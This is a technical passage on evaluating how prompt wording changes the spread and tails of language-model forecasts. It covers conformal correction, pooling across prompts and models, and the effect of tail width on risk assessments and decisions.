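*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* shows how much a result can depend on the researcher's choices. In it, Michelle Vaccaro tested anchoring with nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor and five questions. She analysed the results with and without outliers, which made 2,430 combinations in total.

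The anchoring index varied across models from below zero, meaning answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The typical human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher who tested only three models from different families could have reported consistent human-like anchoring or none, depending on which models they picked.

Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration of how selective reporting could mislead, and it works well as one. It doesn't show that anchoring in models is an illusion. The results vary partly because models and questions differ, and partly by chance. Only the treatment of outliers was purely a choice of analysis, so the 2,430 results came from 1,215 experimental conditions.

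Researchers can analyze the spread of forecasts in many ways. For example, three measures of width, two values to substitute for forecasts of zero, three rules for trimming extreme answers and two ways to treat failed answers give 36 possible analyses of the same data. The analyst should choose the main analysis in advance and publish the results of the others alongside it. Trimming needs particular care because removing extreme answers is often reasonable in a study of averages but can delete the evidence in a study of tails.

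### When better individual predictions worsen the distribution

Huang and Lee's study gives a reason not to choose a prompt by the accuracy of its individual predictions. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash predicted how 340 people had answered two questions in the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey. The questions were whether vaccines are safe and how much confidence people had in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. The models were given each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification.

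The researchers measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. They compared the overall distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution.

On confidence in federal oversight, the formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.046 on average, but its distribution moved 0.036 points further from the real one (95% interval 0.008 to 0.066). With party identification listed last, the formal prompt moved the other two models' distributions 0.074 and 0.088 points closer. The difference between Claude and each of the other models in how the formal prompt affected distributional fit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

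The formula for weighted kappa explains how the two measures can diverge:

kappa = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of real answers + variance of predictions + squared difference in means)

Kappa can rise because the predictions become more spread out, even if they also become less accurate. In a made-up example, the real answers have a variance of 0.57 and the predictions have the correct mean. Predictions with a variance of 0.2 and a mean squared error of 0.50 have a kappa of 0.35. If their variance doubles to 0.4 and the error rises to 0.52, kappa increases to 0.46. Claude's gain in kappa followed this pattern, since its mean squared error rose by 0.017.

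The models also started with very different distributions. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 people would agree that vaccines are safe, and its predictions had only 26% of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, when only 4% did, and its predictions had 164% of the real variance. A wording that increases spread could improve GPT-5.4-mini's distribution and worsen Claude's.

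This is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because it concerns differences between people rather than uncertainty about one outcome. The researchers also chose their comparisons after first looking at the results. But the effect on Claude's distribution appeared with all three versions of the formal prompt. Similarly, a prompt that improves point forecasts may still produce intervals of the wrong width, so the point forecasts and the intervals need separate tests.

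### Tests with known answers

Comparing forecasts from two prompts can show whether their spreads differ, but not which spread is better. Testing both prompts on problems whose answers can be calculated from the rules of probability can give some indication of which is better, without waiting for outcomes.

The coin records in *Same Answer, Different Future* suggest a useful example. A coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, and the model sees some past tosses. If every value of that probability was equally likely beforehand, the correct answers are:

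| Record | Chance that the next toss is heads | Standard deviation of the coin's unknown probability | Chance of at least 9 heads in the next 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 | 58.3% | 13.7 points | 9.4% |
| 60 heads in 100 | 59.8% | 4.8 points | 5.3% |

The two records give almost the same central estimate but very different uncertainty and tail probabilities. Running both through the base and role prompts would show whether the role improves or distorts the response to evidence. The prompt should state the assumed starting probabilities, because different ones would change the answers.

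#### Draws from urns and specified distributions

Other tests describe an urn of coloured balls or a probability distribution and ask the model for draws. The results need a baseline, because even a perfect sampler won't match the target exactly in a small sample. After 20 draws from an urn with 70% red balls, a perfect sampler's results would have an average total variation distance of 0.08 from the target, meaning that 8% of the probability would have to move to match it. With ten equally common colours, the average distance rises to 0.26. Arabi and colleagues subtract a perfect sampler's expected error from the model's error. They call the result excess total variation, and it allows a fair comparison of tests with different numbers of outcomes and draws.

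Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 specified distributions. Each model produced 1,000 draws in one reply and another 1,000 in separate calls. When all the draws came in one reply, the best model passed a statistical test on 40% of the distributions, and the median model on 7%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

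Another of their tests measures spread more directly. They asked six models to describe people whose heights should follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The models' means were reasonably close, from 171.3 to 173.0 cm, but their standard deviations were all too small, from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. In the target distribution, 1.8% of people are taller than 190 cm. DeepSeek V3.2 had the widest spread of the six models, but a bell curve with its mean and standard deviation would put only 0.04% of people above that height. The prompt also specified sex, ethnicity and coat colour, which may have made the task harder.

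A pass-or-fail result can be a poor measure of spread. For continuous distributions, Zhao and colleagues compared the cumulative curves of 1,000 model draws and 1,000 reference draws. At their 1% significance level, a model fails only if the largest gap between the curves exceeds about 0.073. A bell curve whose standard deviation is 20% too small has a largest gap of only 0.054 from the correct one, so it would often pass. Reporting the ratio of standard deviations or quantiles is better.

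#### Finding where the error arises

Asking a model both to state a distribution and to sample from it helps show where an error comes from. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which has 448 sampling tests across 40 distributions, distinguishes models that get the distribution wrong from those that get it roughly right but repeat a narrow set of answers. A new wording might fix one of these problems without affecting the other.

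A model may name a distribution correctly without understanding it. The small Qwen model tested by Arabi and colleagues identified the type and parameters of most distributions correctly, but when asked to write out outcomes with their probabilities, it produced lists that were typically 0.71 from the target in total variation distance. This is another reason to test the format that the final application will use. On human behaviour tasks, for example, *BehaviorBench* ranked the specialised model Centaur-70B second for the accuracy of its sampled distributions and last for its stated ones.

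A test that uses token probabilities should also check whether the order and names of the options affect them. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) gave models descriptions of coins, dice and similar situations with known odds. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the first of two options whatever the odds, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured the second. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), changing the order of five equally likely options also changed which ones a model sampled most. A test should use the same order in every prompt or randomise it in the same way.

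A model may also assign some probability to words that aren't valid options. Dixon records this as "unexpressed mass". Rescaling the valid options to total 100% would hide it.

Known-answer tests are most useful for rejecting prompts, since a wording that distorts the spread when the evidence is fully specified is hard to trust when it isn't. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a prompt will produce good forecasts, because solving an urn problem may only require arithmetic, whereas forecasting a copper price also depends on judging what information is missing.

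### Consistency and real outcomes

Real forecasting questions allow some checks before they resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models gave equal probabilities to paraphrased questions and whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. Their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistency. For an event with probability a and its opposite with probability b, it is

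score = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The threshold for failure was 0.01, roughly the score for answers of 50% and 60%. Near zero, a smaller gap can cross that threshold. Answers of 1% and 96%, which imply tail probabilities of 1% and 4%, score 0.0103 and fail. But answers of 4% and 93%, which imply 4% and 7%, score only 0.0044 and pass, even though the second tail probability is nearly twice the first. For important tails, the analyst should also compare the two implied probabilities directly.

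Consistency is only indirect evidence of accuracy. In tests with GPT-4o, o1-preview and other models from 2024, some types of consistency correlated above 0.9 with forecasting accuracy across systems, while others were barely informative. Forcing forecasts to satisfy selected consistency checks didn't make them more accurate.

Only outcomes can show whether a stated tail is right. The safest method is to save forecasts made today and compare them with the outcomes later. Tests on past events are faster but have several problems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes these problems with examples from published benchmarks.

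The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. If a test in 2025 includes only resolved questions, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can appear only if the answer is yes, since a no could not be known until 2036. This matters for tails because the test will include too many rare events that happened, so well-calibrated forecasts will appear to give them too little probability. A test can avoid this bias by including only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

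A model may also have learned about events after its official training cutoff. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model returned the correct date, 15 November, though this could have been a guess based on earlier reports. If only one of two prompts mentions a date, that prompt might produce narrower intervals because the date helps the model recall the outcome. Both prompts should contain the same dates, and it is safer to test on events after the model's release.

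Errors in the recorded outcomes can badly distort estimates of small tails. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool determined the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives 1% to many events, but 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, whether or not the event happened. About 3% of the events will be recorded as happening, so the forecasts will look like a third of what they should be. Researchers should recheck every apparent tail event and a sample of the rest.

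Related questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. A single election can affect dozens of forecasts, and a model that guesses it correctly can look skilful on all of them. If the 185 questions come in groups of five, and misses within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 333. Using questions from several separate periods makes the result depend less on one event.

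An average score over all questions can hide changes in the tails. Suppose 50 questions have a 50% chance of resolving yes and another 50 have a 5% chance. Forecasting those chances gives an expected average Brier score of 0.149. Predicting every 5% question perfectly would improve the average only to 0.125, while improving the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would bring it to 0.099. The analyst should therefore score the tail questions separately, using both a calibration measure and a score that rewards informative forecasts.

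### Common false alarms

| Apparent result | Possible cause | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| The interval for a price widens | The whole forecast moved up | Log width stays the same |
| The range for a probability narrows | The centre moved towards 0% or 100% | Width in log odds stays the same |
| The role changes the spread | Any rewording or extra text has a similar effect | The paraphrase or irrelevant sentence changes it as much |
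| The new wording narrows the intervals | Only the old prompt stated the confidence level | The effect disappears when both prompts state it |
| The tail vanishes | The model rounded a small probability to zero | The effect depends heavily on the number that replaces zero |
| The new prompt gives more confident forecasts | The model refused the hardest questions | Refusals differ between prompts, and questions answered under both show no change |
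| Forecasts differ between prompts | The model changed between test dates | Repeating the old prompt today gives a different result from before |
| Run-to-run spread increases | Each run found different articles | The effect disappears with saved articles |
| A small effect looks highly significant | The analysis counted repeats as separate questions | Resampling by question gives a much wider confidence interval |
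| One of many wordings works | Chance | The result fails the correction for multiple comparisons or disappears on new questions |
| Samples don't match a known distribution | There were too few draws | A perfect sampler would have a similar error |
| Narrow intervals have excellent coverage | The model knew the outcomes | Coverage falls on events after the model's release |
| The stated tails are too thin | Some recorded outcomes are wrong | The excess misses disappear after someone rechecks them |

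## Correcting and combining forecasts from different prompts

When a prompt gives intervals that are too narrow, correcting the answers may be easier than finding a better prompt. An analyst can widen the intervals in line with past misses, repeat the question, pool forecasts from several prompts, or set the spread with a rule that the model doesn't control. Only widening by past misses comes with a coverage guarantee, and forecasting can easily break the condition that the guarantee depends on.

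### Conformal correction

Conformal correction uses resolved questions to work out how much wider a model's intervals should have been. Epstein and colleagues applied it to FermiEval, where intervals labelled 99% had covered only about 65% of the answers. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n resolved questions, using one prompt and one confidence level, 1 − α.
2. Score each interval by how far the truth y fell outside it: s = max(l − y, y − u). The score is negative if the truth was inside.
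3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. Subtract q from the lower bound of each new interval and add q to the upper bound.

Suppose a model has given 90% intervals for 19 past months of sales, in thousands of units. Five outcomes fell outside their intervals, by 31, 22, 14, 9 and 3, so coverage was 74%. Since k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, q is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores, which is 22. If the next interval is 80 to 120, extending it by 22 at each end gives 58 to 142. If the model's past intervals had been too wide, q could be negative, and the correction would narrow the next interval.

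The guarantee comes from counting. If nothing distinguishes the new month from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than q. This holds for any model and any shape of errors, provided there are enough questions. A 90% interval requires at least nine, a 95% interval at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99.

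Epstein and colleagues learned the correction from 500 questions and tested it on 500 others. Coverage came close to the target for every model. The average interval score improved by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%, so the correction helped most where the raw intervals' coverage was furthest from the stated level.

The method has also worked on real forecasts, though not ones from language models. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) corrected weather forecasts made 1 to 15 days ahead. Most of the original ranges were too narrow and some were too wide. The correction fixed both problems and barely changed the overall score. But weather forecasters get new outcomes every day, while a company might resolve only a dozen sales forecasts a year.

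*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that the method works even when a model's initial error estimate is zero. An analyst can therefore create a useful baseline for a language model by treating each median as a zero-width interval and correcting it, then compare this baseline with the model's own intervals after correction. If the two have similar interval scores, the model's original widths contained little useful information.

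#### Where the guarantee stops

The counting argument assumes that the old and new questions are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. This is plausible for FermiEval, where both sets came from one collection. But real forecasts follow one another in time, and a correction learned from commodity prices in a calm year will probably be too small in a crisis.

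A new prompt also breaks the assumption. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and its 90% intervals extend 1.2 standard deviations either side of the centre, which gives 77% coverage. The correction adds about 0.45 standard deviations to each side, bringing coverage to 90%. With the same correction, coverage falls to 84% if a reworded prompt makes the raw intervals 20% narrower, and rises to 94% if it makes them 20% wider. The analyst can calculate a new q without waiting for new outcomes by running the new prompt on the same resolved questions, provided the model didn't learn the answers in training.

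Coverage can also be correct on average but differ widely between questions, because q is the same for all of them. If half the questions are easy and the other half have errors three times as large, but the model gives them all intervals of the same width, a correction that achieves 90% coverage overall would cover nearly 100% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones. Dividing each score by the width of its interval before sorting, then multiplying q by the width of the new interval, makes the correction larger where the model was less certain. This helps only if the model gives wider intervals for harder questions.

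A symmetric correction can reach 90% coverage and still get the tails wrong. If the truth is one standard deviation above the model's centre on average, almost all the misses can be on the upper side, so outcomes exceed the supposed 95th percentile about 10% of the time. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate a separate q for each bound, using l − y for the lower one and y − u for the upper one, with α/2 in place of α. A 90% interval then requires at least 19 resolved questions. This method still doesn't measure how much probability lies far beyond the bounds.

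Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of past questions the analyst might have had. With only 19 past questions, the true coverage of the corrected intervals has about a one in 12 chance of being below 80%.

### Asking many times

Without resolved questions, an analyst can try to recover the width missing from a model's intervals by repeating the prompt. For a 90% interval, Epstein and colleagues' estimator takes the 5th percentile of the lower bounds across runs and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. This can recover the missing width if their perception tunnel hypothesis is right.

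Suppose the full distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the correct 90% interval is 67 to 133. If each answer covers a slice containing 65% of the probability, a typical answer would be 84 to 116. Across runs, the lower bound would vary between 63 and 94 and the upper bound between 106 and 137. The estimator would recover 67 and 133. Averaging the bounds instead would give about 82 to 118, which covers only 62% of outcomes.

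The estimator works only if the slice moves evenly across the whole distribution from run to run, the model calculates its bounds correctly, and the full distribution is calibrated. It barely improves forecasts from a model that always writes a range of conventional width, and it can make other intervals too wide. For example, if the bounds vary around the correct values of 67 and 133 with a standard deviation of 10, the estimator returns 51 to 149, which would cover nearly 99% of outcomes.

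The paper's abstract lists quantile adjustment among the methods that reduce overconfidence, but the paper reports results only for conformal correction and token probabilities. The estimator is therefore supported only by a proof that relies on an untested assumption. It also needs many runs at high confidence levels, because estimating the 0.5th percentile takes at least a couple of hundred.

Repeating a request for a bare number is even less promising. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models. They split each error, measured in powers of ten, into three parts:

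error = the model's overall bias + its average error on this question, relative to that bias + the deviation of this run

Averaging many runs removes only the part of the error that varies between runs. For the median model, differences between questions accounted for 90.6% of the error variance and differences between runs for the rest. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

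With that split, 30 runs give about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The standard deviation between runs would be only 31% of the standard deviation of the errors. If errors followed a bell curve and the model had no overall bias, a 90% interval based on run-to-run spread would cover about 40% of outcomes. The percentages may differ for larger models or forecasting questions, since the largest of these models had 72 billion parameters and none answered forecasting questions, but the same calculation applies to any model that repeats its mistakes from run to run.

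### Pooling forecasts from several prompts

When two prompt wordings give different distributions, the analyst can average their probabilities or their quantiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls these vertical and horizontal averaging, after the direction in which each method averages the two cumulative curves on a chart.

Suppose one prompt gives a bell curve with a mean of 90 and another gives one with a mean of 110, both with a standard deviation of 20. By the law of total variance, averaging the probabilities gives a variance of 400 + 100 = 500, or a standard deviation of 22.4. Averaging the quantiles gives a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. As *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes, the two methods always have the same mean, and averaging quantiles never gives the larger variance. The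 difference matters more in the tails, where averaging probabilities gives a 1.2% chance of exceeding 150 and averaging quantiles gives 0.6%.

Whether to average probabilities or quantiles depends on why the forecasts differ. If the prompts describe different possibilities, such as a strike that happens and one that doesn't, averaging the probabilities is correct, with each forecast weighted by the chance of its scenario. The combined forecast may correctly have two peaks. If both prompts ask the same question and the centre shifts only because of the wording, the shift is noise, and averaging quantiles cancels some of it while keeping the typical stated spread.

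Quantile averaging assumes that the individual spreads are about right, so *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) uses it to combine forecasts that are already calibrated. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that averaged probabilities are generally underconfident. It also cites work in which averaged quantiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases.

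Averaging probabilities widens the forecast, but rarely by the right amount to correct the overconfidence that language models usually start with. If a model's 90% intervals cover 75% of outcomes and its errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be 43% wider. In the example, averaging probabilities increases the standard deviation by only 12%. The means would have to be about 80 and 120 to make up the difference, and there is no reason for the disagreement between two wordings to match the model's overconfidence. It is better to pool the forecasts by whichever rule suits the question and then apply conformal correction to the pooled intervals, keeping the set of prompts fixed.

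For yes/no events and bins, a third option is logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to total 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this method as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. If one prompt gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% and the logarithmic pool is about 1%. The method's weakness is that a single zero makes the pooled probability zero. Models often round small probabilities, so one answer rounded to zero could remove a risk from the forecast.

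#### Many phrasings and personas

A more ambitious proposal is to send the same question to several models, in many phrasings and under many personas, and study how the answers vary instead of only averaging them. One model could choose which variations to try next. This is a good way to find out what a forecast depends on. If the probability jumps whenever the prompt mentions a particular article, the analyst should look at that article.

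The range of answers isn't a forecast interval, though, because its width depends on which phrasings and personas someone happened to include. As the simulated panel of economists showed, thousands of personas can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong by 20 times their spread.

Varying the prompts also seems to have little effect on accuracy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a team different instructions for approaching a problem, the team's error fell, but the drop wasn't significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Raising the temperature changed the error by about 1% at most.

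### Why agreement between models can mislead

Using different models provides more independent answers than rewording a prompt, but not many more. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models, compared with 0.91 between two answers from the same model. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams made from each model alone, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tested significantly beat the best single-model team.

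Part of the problem was that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. This shared bias is especially harmful when forecasting extremes, because every model errs in the same direction.

Three rounds of debate between the models reduced the spread of forecasts within teams by 93% but left the errors that team members shared on each question almost unchanged. Someone who used the remaining spread to measure uncertainty would have become far more confident with almost no gain in accuracy.

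Multiple-choice tests show similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one large collection of results, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

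The evidence from actual forecasts is harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models acted as "a single oracle with noise".

That figure is much weaker evidence than it appears. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so two models' errors on a question share the same outcome. Suppose two models choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The estimation study largely avoids this problem because the researchers removed the trend in the errors with the size of the true answer, and different models'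 average errors still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

The average bias in Spiro's data is better evidence of shared error. All three models gave too much probability to "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points. If these models agreed that an event had a 15% chance, their agreement would therefore be poor evidence against a true risk of 4%.

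#### Learning weights from past questions

If models share errors, weights learned from resolved questions might do better than a plain average. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested this with 15 models and one prompt, learning the weights from 160 prediction-market questions and testing them on 94 later ones that resolved after every model's training cutoff. Logistic regression, a standard method of learning weights, did better than the plain average, with a Brier score of 0.241 compared with 0.313. A model's weight was more closely related to how independent its errors were than to its accuracy, and nine of the 15 weights were negative.

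Douven sees this as crowd wisdom based on complementary errors, but pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50% would explain much of the gain more simply. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The plain average did worse than that, and the learned weights did only slightly better. A formula that used just two models scored 0.243, even though it can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%. Pulling forecasts towards 50% helps on ordinary questions but is useless for estimating a 1% risk.

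### Taking the spread out of the model's hands

Of the two remaining approaches, one sets the spread by a fixed rule, and the other trains the model to produce specified distributions.

#### A table of evidence types

*LEAP*, the system that assesses each piece of evidence in a separate call, uses a table to set the standard deviation for numerical evidence instead of letting the model choose it. The model extracts a value and describes the evidence, and the table converts the description into a relative standard deviation. The starting value is 0.08 for a direct report of the quantity, 0.18 for an indirect signal and 0.45 for background context. Multipliers then adjust this value for source quality, evidence strength and other features.

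For example, an indirect signal that gives a range, comes from a low-grade source, is weak and unreliable, and only partly matches the question gets a standard deviation of 0.18 × 1.15 × 1.20 × 1.15 × 1.05 = 0.30 times the quantity's scale, or 30 if the scale is 100. A recent, direct and reliable report from a top source gets the minimum of 0.03, or 3 on the same scale. LEAP then combines the signals with a starting distribution using Bayes' rule for normal distributions, as in the earlier sales example.

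The table makes the spread reproducible, but the final width again doesn't depend on whether the reports agree. Suppose two top-quality reports give 80 and 120, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the starting distribution is very wide. The combined forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 2.1. Its 90% interval is 96.5 to 103.5, which excludes both 80 and 120. The normal curve also can't represent skew or heavy tails.

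The table also doesn't fully prevent the prompt's wording from affecting the spread, because the model still chooses the labels. Changing one label from "strong" to "weak" makes that item's standard deviation 41% larger. LEAP's published tests don't include rewordings.

On a subset of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points, compared with 18 for a single call that read all the evidence. Without the step that groups reports from the same source, the gap was 16 points. But this measure applies to choices between options, not numerical ranges. Of the full benchmark's 347 tasks, only 52 had numerical answers and fewer than half were forecasting questions. The results support assessing evidence separately more than they support the particular numbers in the table.

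#### Training a model to sample properly

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models to draw numbers from distributions named in the prompt. They used 24 types of distribution in training and included 12 new types in the tests. The distance between the models' samples and the target distribution typically fell by a factor of two to four.

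They also tested four versions of the prompt, including one that began with an irrelevant sentence about the weather and one that rewrote the parameters as computer-readable data. Every model matched the target better with its worst prompt after training than with its best prompt before training. With Qwen3-14B, the mismatch between token probabilities and target (zero is a perfect match) ranged from 3.0 to 4.5 before training and from 0.33 to 0.36 afterwards. This is the clearest evidence that training can make a distribution less sensitive to wording.

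The benefit for forecasting is indirect, because real questions don't come with a stated distribution. If a model predicts that sales will follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, when 20 would be right, the training might teach it to sample faithfully from the wrong curve. Baldelli and colleagues say explicitly that their goal is different from calibrating a model's uncertainty about the world. They also note that an ordinary random number generator is exact and more efficient when the distribution is already written down. The training could still make repeated answers match stated distributions more closely, which would be useful for simulations, but no one has tested that on forecasts.

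The method lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 62% to 2% or 3%, depending on the training method, but didn't lower Qwen3-14B's. It also moves probability from the far tails to the edges of a limited range, which distorts heavy-tailed distributions.

### Choosing a remedy by the number of resolved questions

The counts below are for numerical questions that the current model answered with the current prompt, and whose outcomes it could not have known.

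| Resolved questions | Suggested approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Average quantiles over a few rewordings, then widen by a factor borrowed from a similar benchmark | No guarantee, and the factor may not fit the task |
| 9 to 18 | Conformal correction for a 90% interval | The single worst score determines q |
| 19 to 98 | Conformal correction, with a separate q for each bound if the tails matter | True coverage may be several points off target |
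| 99 to a few hundred | Also correct 99% intervals, and compare with the zero-width baseline | Too few questions for reliable corrections by topic |
| Many hundreds | Separate corrections for different kinds of question, and learned weights for prompts or models | Old weights and corrections may not suit new conditions |

For the first row, Qin and Andriushchenko's coverage figures give a rough starting point. If errors followed a bell curve, their models' 90% intervals would have needed to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to reach 90% coverage, with width measured in logs for positive quantities. Borrowing a factor of 1.5 from these figures is crude, but probably more accurate than leaving the intervals unchanged.

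Yes/no forecasts need a different correction. The usual approach is to fit two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes:

corrected log odds = a + b × original log odds

With a at zero and b at 0.7, a forecast of 2% becomes 6%. But most of the evidence for b usually comes from forecasts in the middle of the scale, so a correction that works well at 30% can be badly wrong at 2%. An analyst with few resolved questions for forecasts near 2% should report both the original and corrected probabilities.

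## Using the forecasts in decision aids and risk assessments

Some decisions use only the middle of a forecast, so a prompt wording that changes just the spread doesn't affect them, but others depend mostly on the tail. Risk assessments are especially sensitive to changes in spread because analysts often multiply several uncertain forecasts, and the spread of each adds to the spread of the result.

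### Which decisions depend on the tail

The narrow and wide lognormal forecasts discussed earlier both have a median of 100, with 90% intervals of 50 to 200 and 25 to 400, respectively.

| Decision | What it uses | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order stock when a shortage and a surplus cost the same | Median | 100 | 100 |
| Set aside money for the expected harm | Mean | 109 | 143 |
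| Stockpile when a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus | q90 | 172 | 294 |
| Price insurance against losses above 200 | Average payout | 2.1 | 31 |
| Keep the chance of exceeding 500 below 1% | Tail mass | 0.007%, passes | 2.8%, fails |

A shop that loses as much on an unsold unit as on a missed sale should order the median and can ignore the spread. A hospital stockpiling a drug can't, because running out costs far more than having some left over. The stock level with the lowest expected cost is the quantile

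best quantile = (cost of one unit short)/(cost of one unit short + cost of one unit left over)

If a missing dose costs nine times as much as an unused one, the hospital should stock up to q90, which is 172 doses under the narrow forecast and 294 under the wide one. Insurance is even more sensitive to the forecast's spread. The break-even premium for a policy that covers losses above 200 is about 15 times as high under the wide forecast as under the narrow one.

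Safety limits often concern only extreme outcomes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the same research organisation, SaferAI, gives the US nuclear regulator's benchmark for reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A model that answers in whole percentages is no use for limits like these, because its smallest answer above zero, 1%, is a hundred times the nuclear benchmark.

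Small forecast errors matter even for less extreme risks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. If each such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. If a language model had replaced the experts, a rewording that moved its answer by one percentage point would have had nearly as large an effect as the 1.2-point increase from the hypothetical capabilities.

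### Multiplying four uncertain factors

Suppose an analyst estimates annual harm by multiplying the number of incidents, the share that cause damage, the number of people affected by each damaging incident and the cost per person. The four factors are independent, and each has the same shape as the narrow forecast, with a 90% interval from half its median to twice its median and a log standard deviation of 0.42. The variances of the factors' logarithms add, so the estimate of annual harm has a log standard deviation of 0.42 × √4 = 0.84.

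The median of the total is the product of the four medians. A harm ten times the median is ln 10 = 2.30 higher on the log scale, or 2.73 standard deviations, so the probability of a harm at least that large is about 0.3%.

If a different wording makes each interval run from a quarter of the median to four times the median, the total's log standard deviation doubles to 1.69. Ten times the median is then only 1.37 standard deviations above the median, and the probability of exceeding it rises to about 8.6%. Expected harm becomes 2.9 times as large, going from 1.43 to 4.14 times the median. Every median is unchanged, so someone who compared only best guesses would think the two assessments were identical.

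The lognormal curve suits quantities and small probabilities, but it would be wrong for a factor such as a 40% chance of success, which can't quadruple without exceeding 100%.

Multiplying the upper bounds doesn't give the upper bound of the total. With the narrower intervals, the total's 95th percentile is four times the median harm, but the four upper bounds multiply to 16 times the median, a level the total has only a 0.05% chance of exceeding.

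#### When one template biases every factor

If an analyst uses the same prompt template to fill in all four factors, the estimates share a source of error. The table starts from the narrower intervals and changes one thing at a time.

| Effect of the template | Chance of harm above ten times the original median | Expected harm, as a multiple of that median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| Raises every median by 20% | 3.1% | 3.0 |
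| Makes the errors in any two factors correlate at 0.5 on the log scale | 4.2% | 2.4 |
| Doubles the log width of every interval | 8.6% | 4.1 |

A 20% increase in one factor could easily be mistaken for noise, but the same increase in all four factors roughly doubles the median harm (1.2⁴ = 2.07) and makes the tail about ten times as likely. Some of these shifts might have cancelled out if the analyst had used a different wording for each factor. A template that narrows the wider intervals by 20% on the log scale cuts the tail probability from 8.6% to 4.4% and expected harm by 40%.

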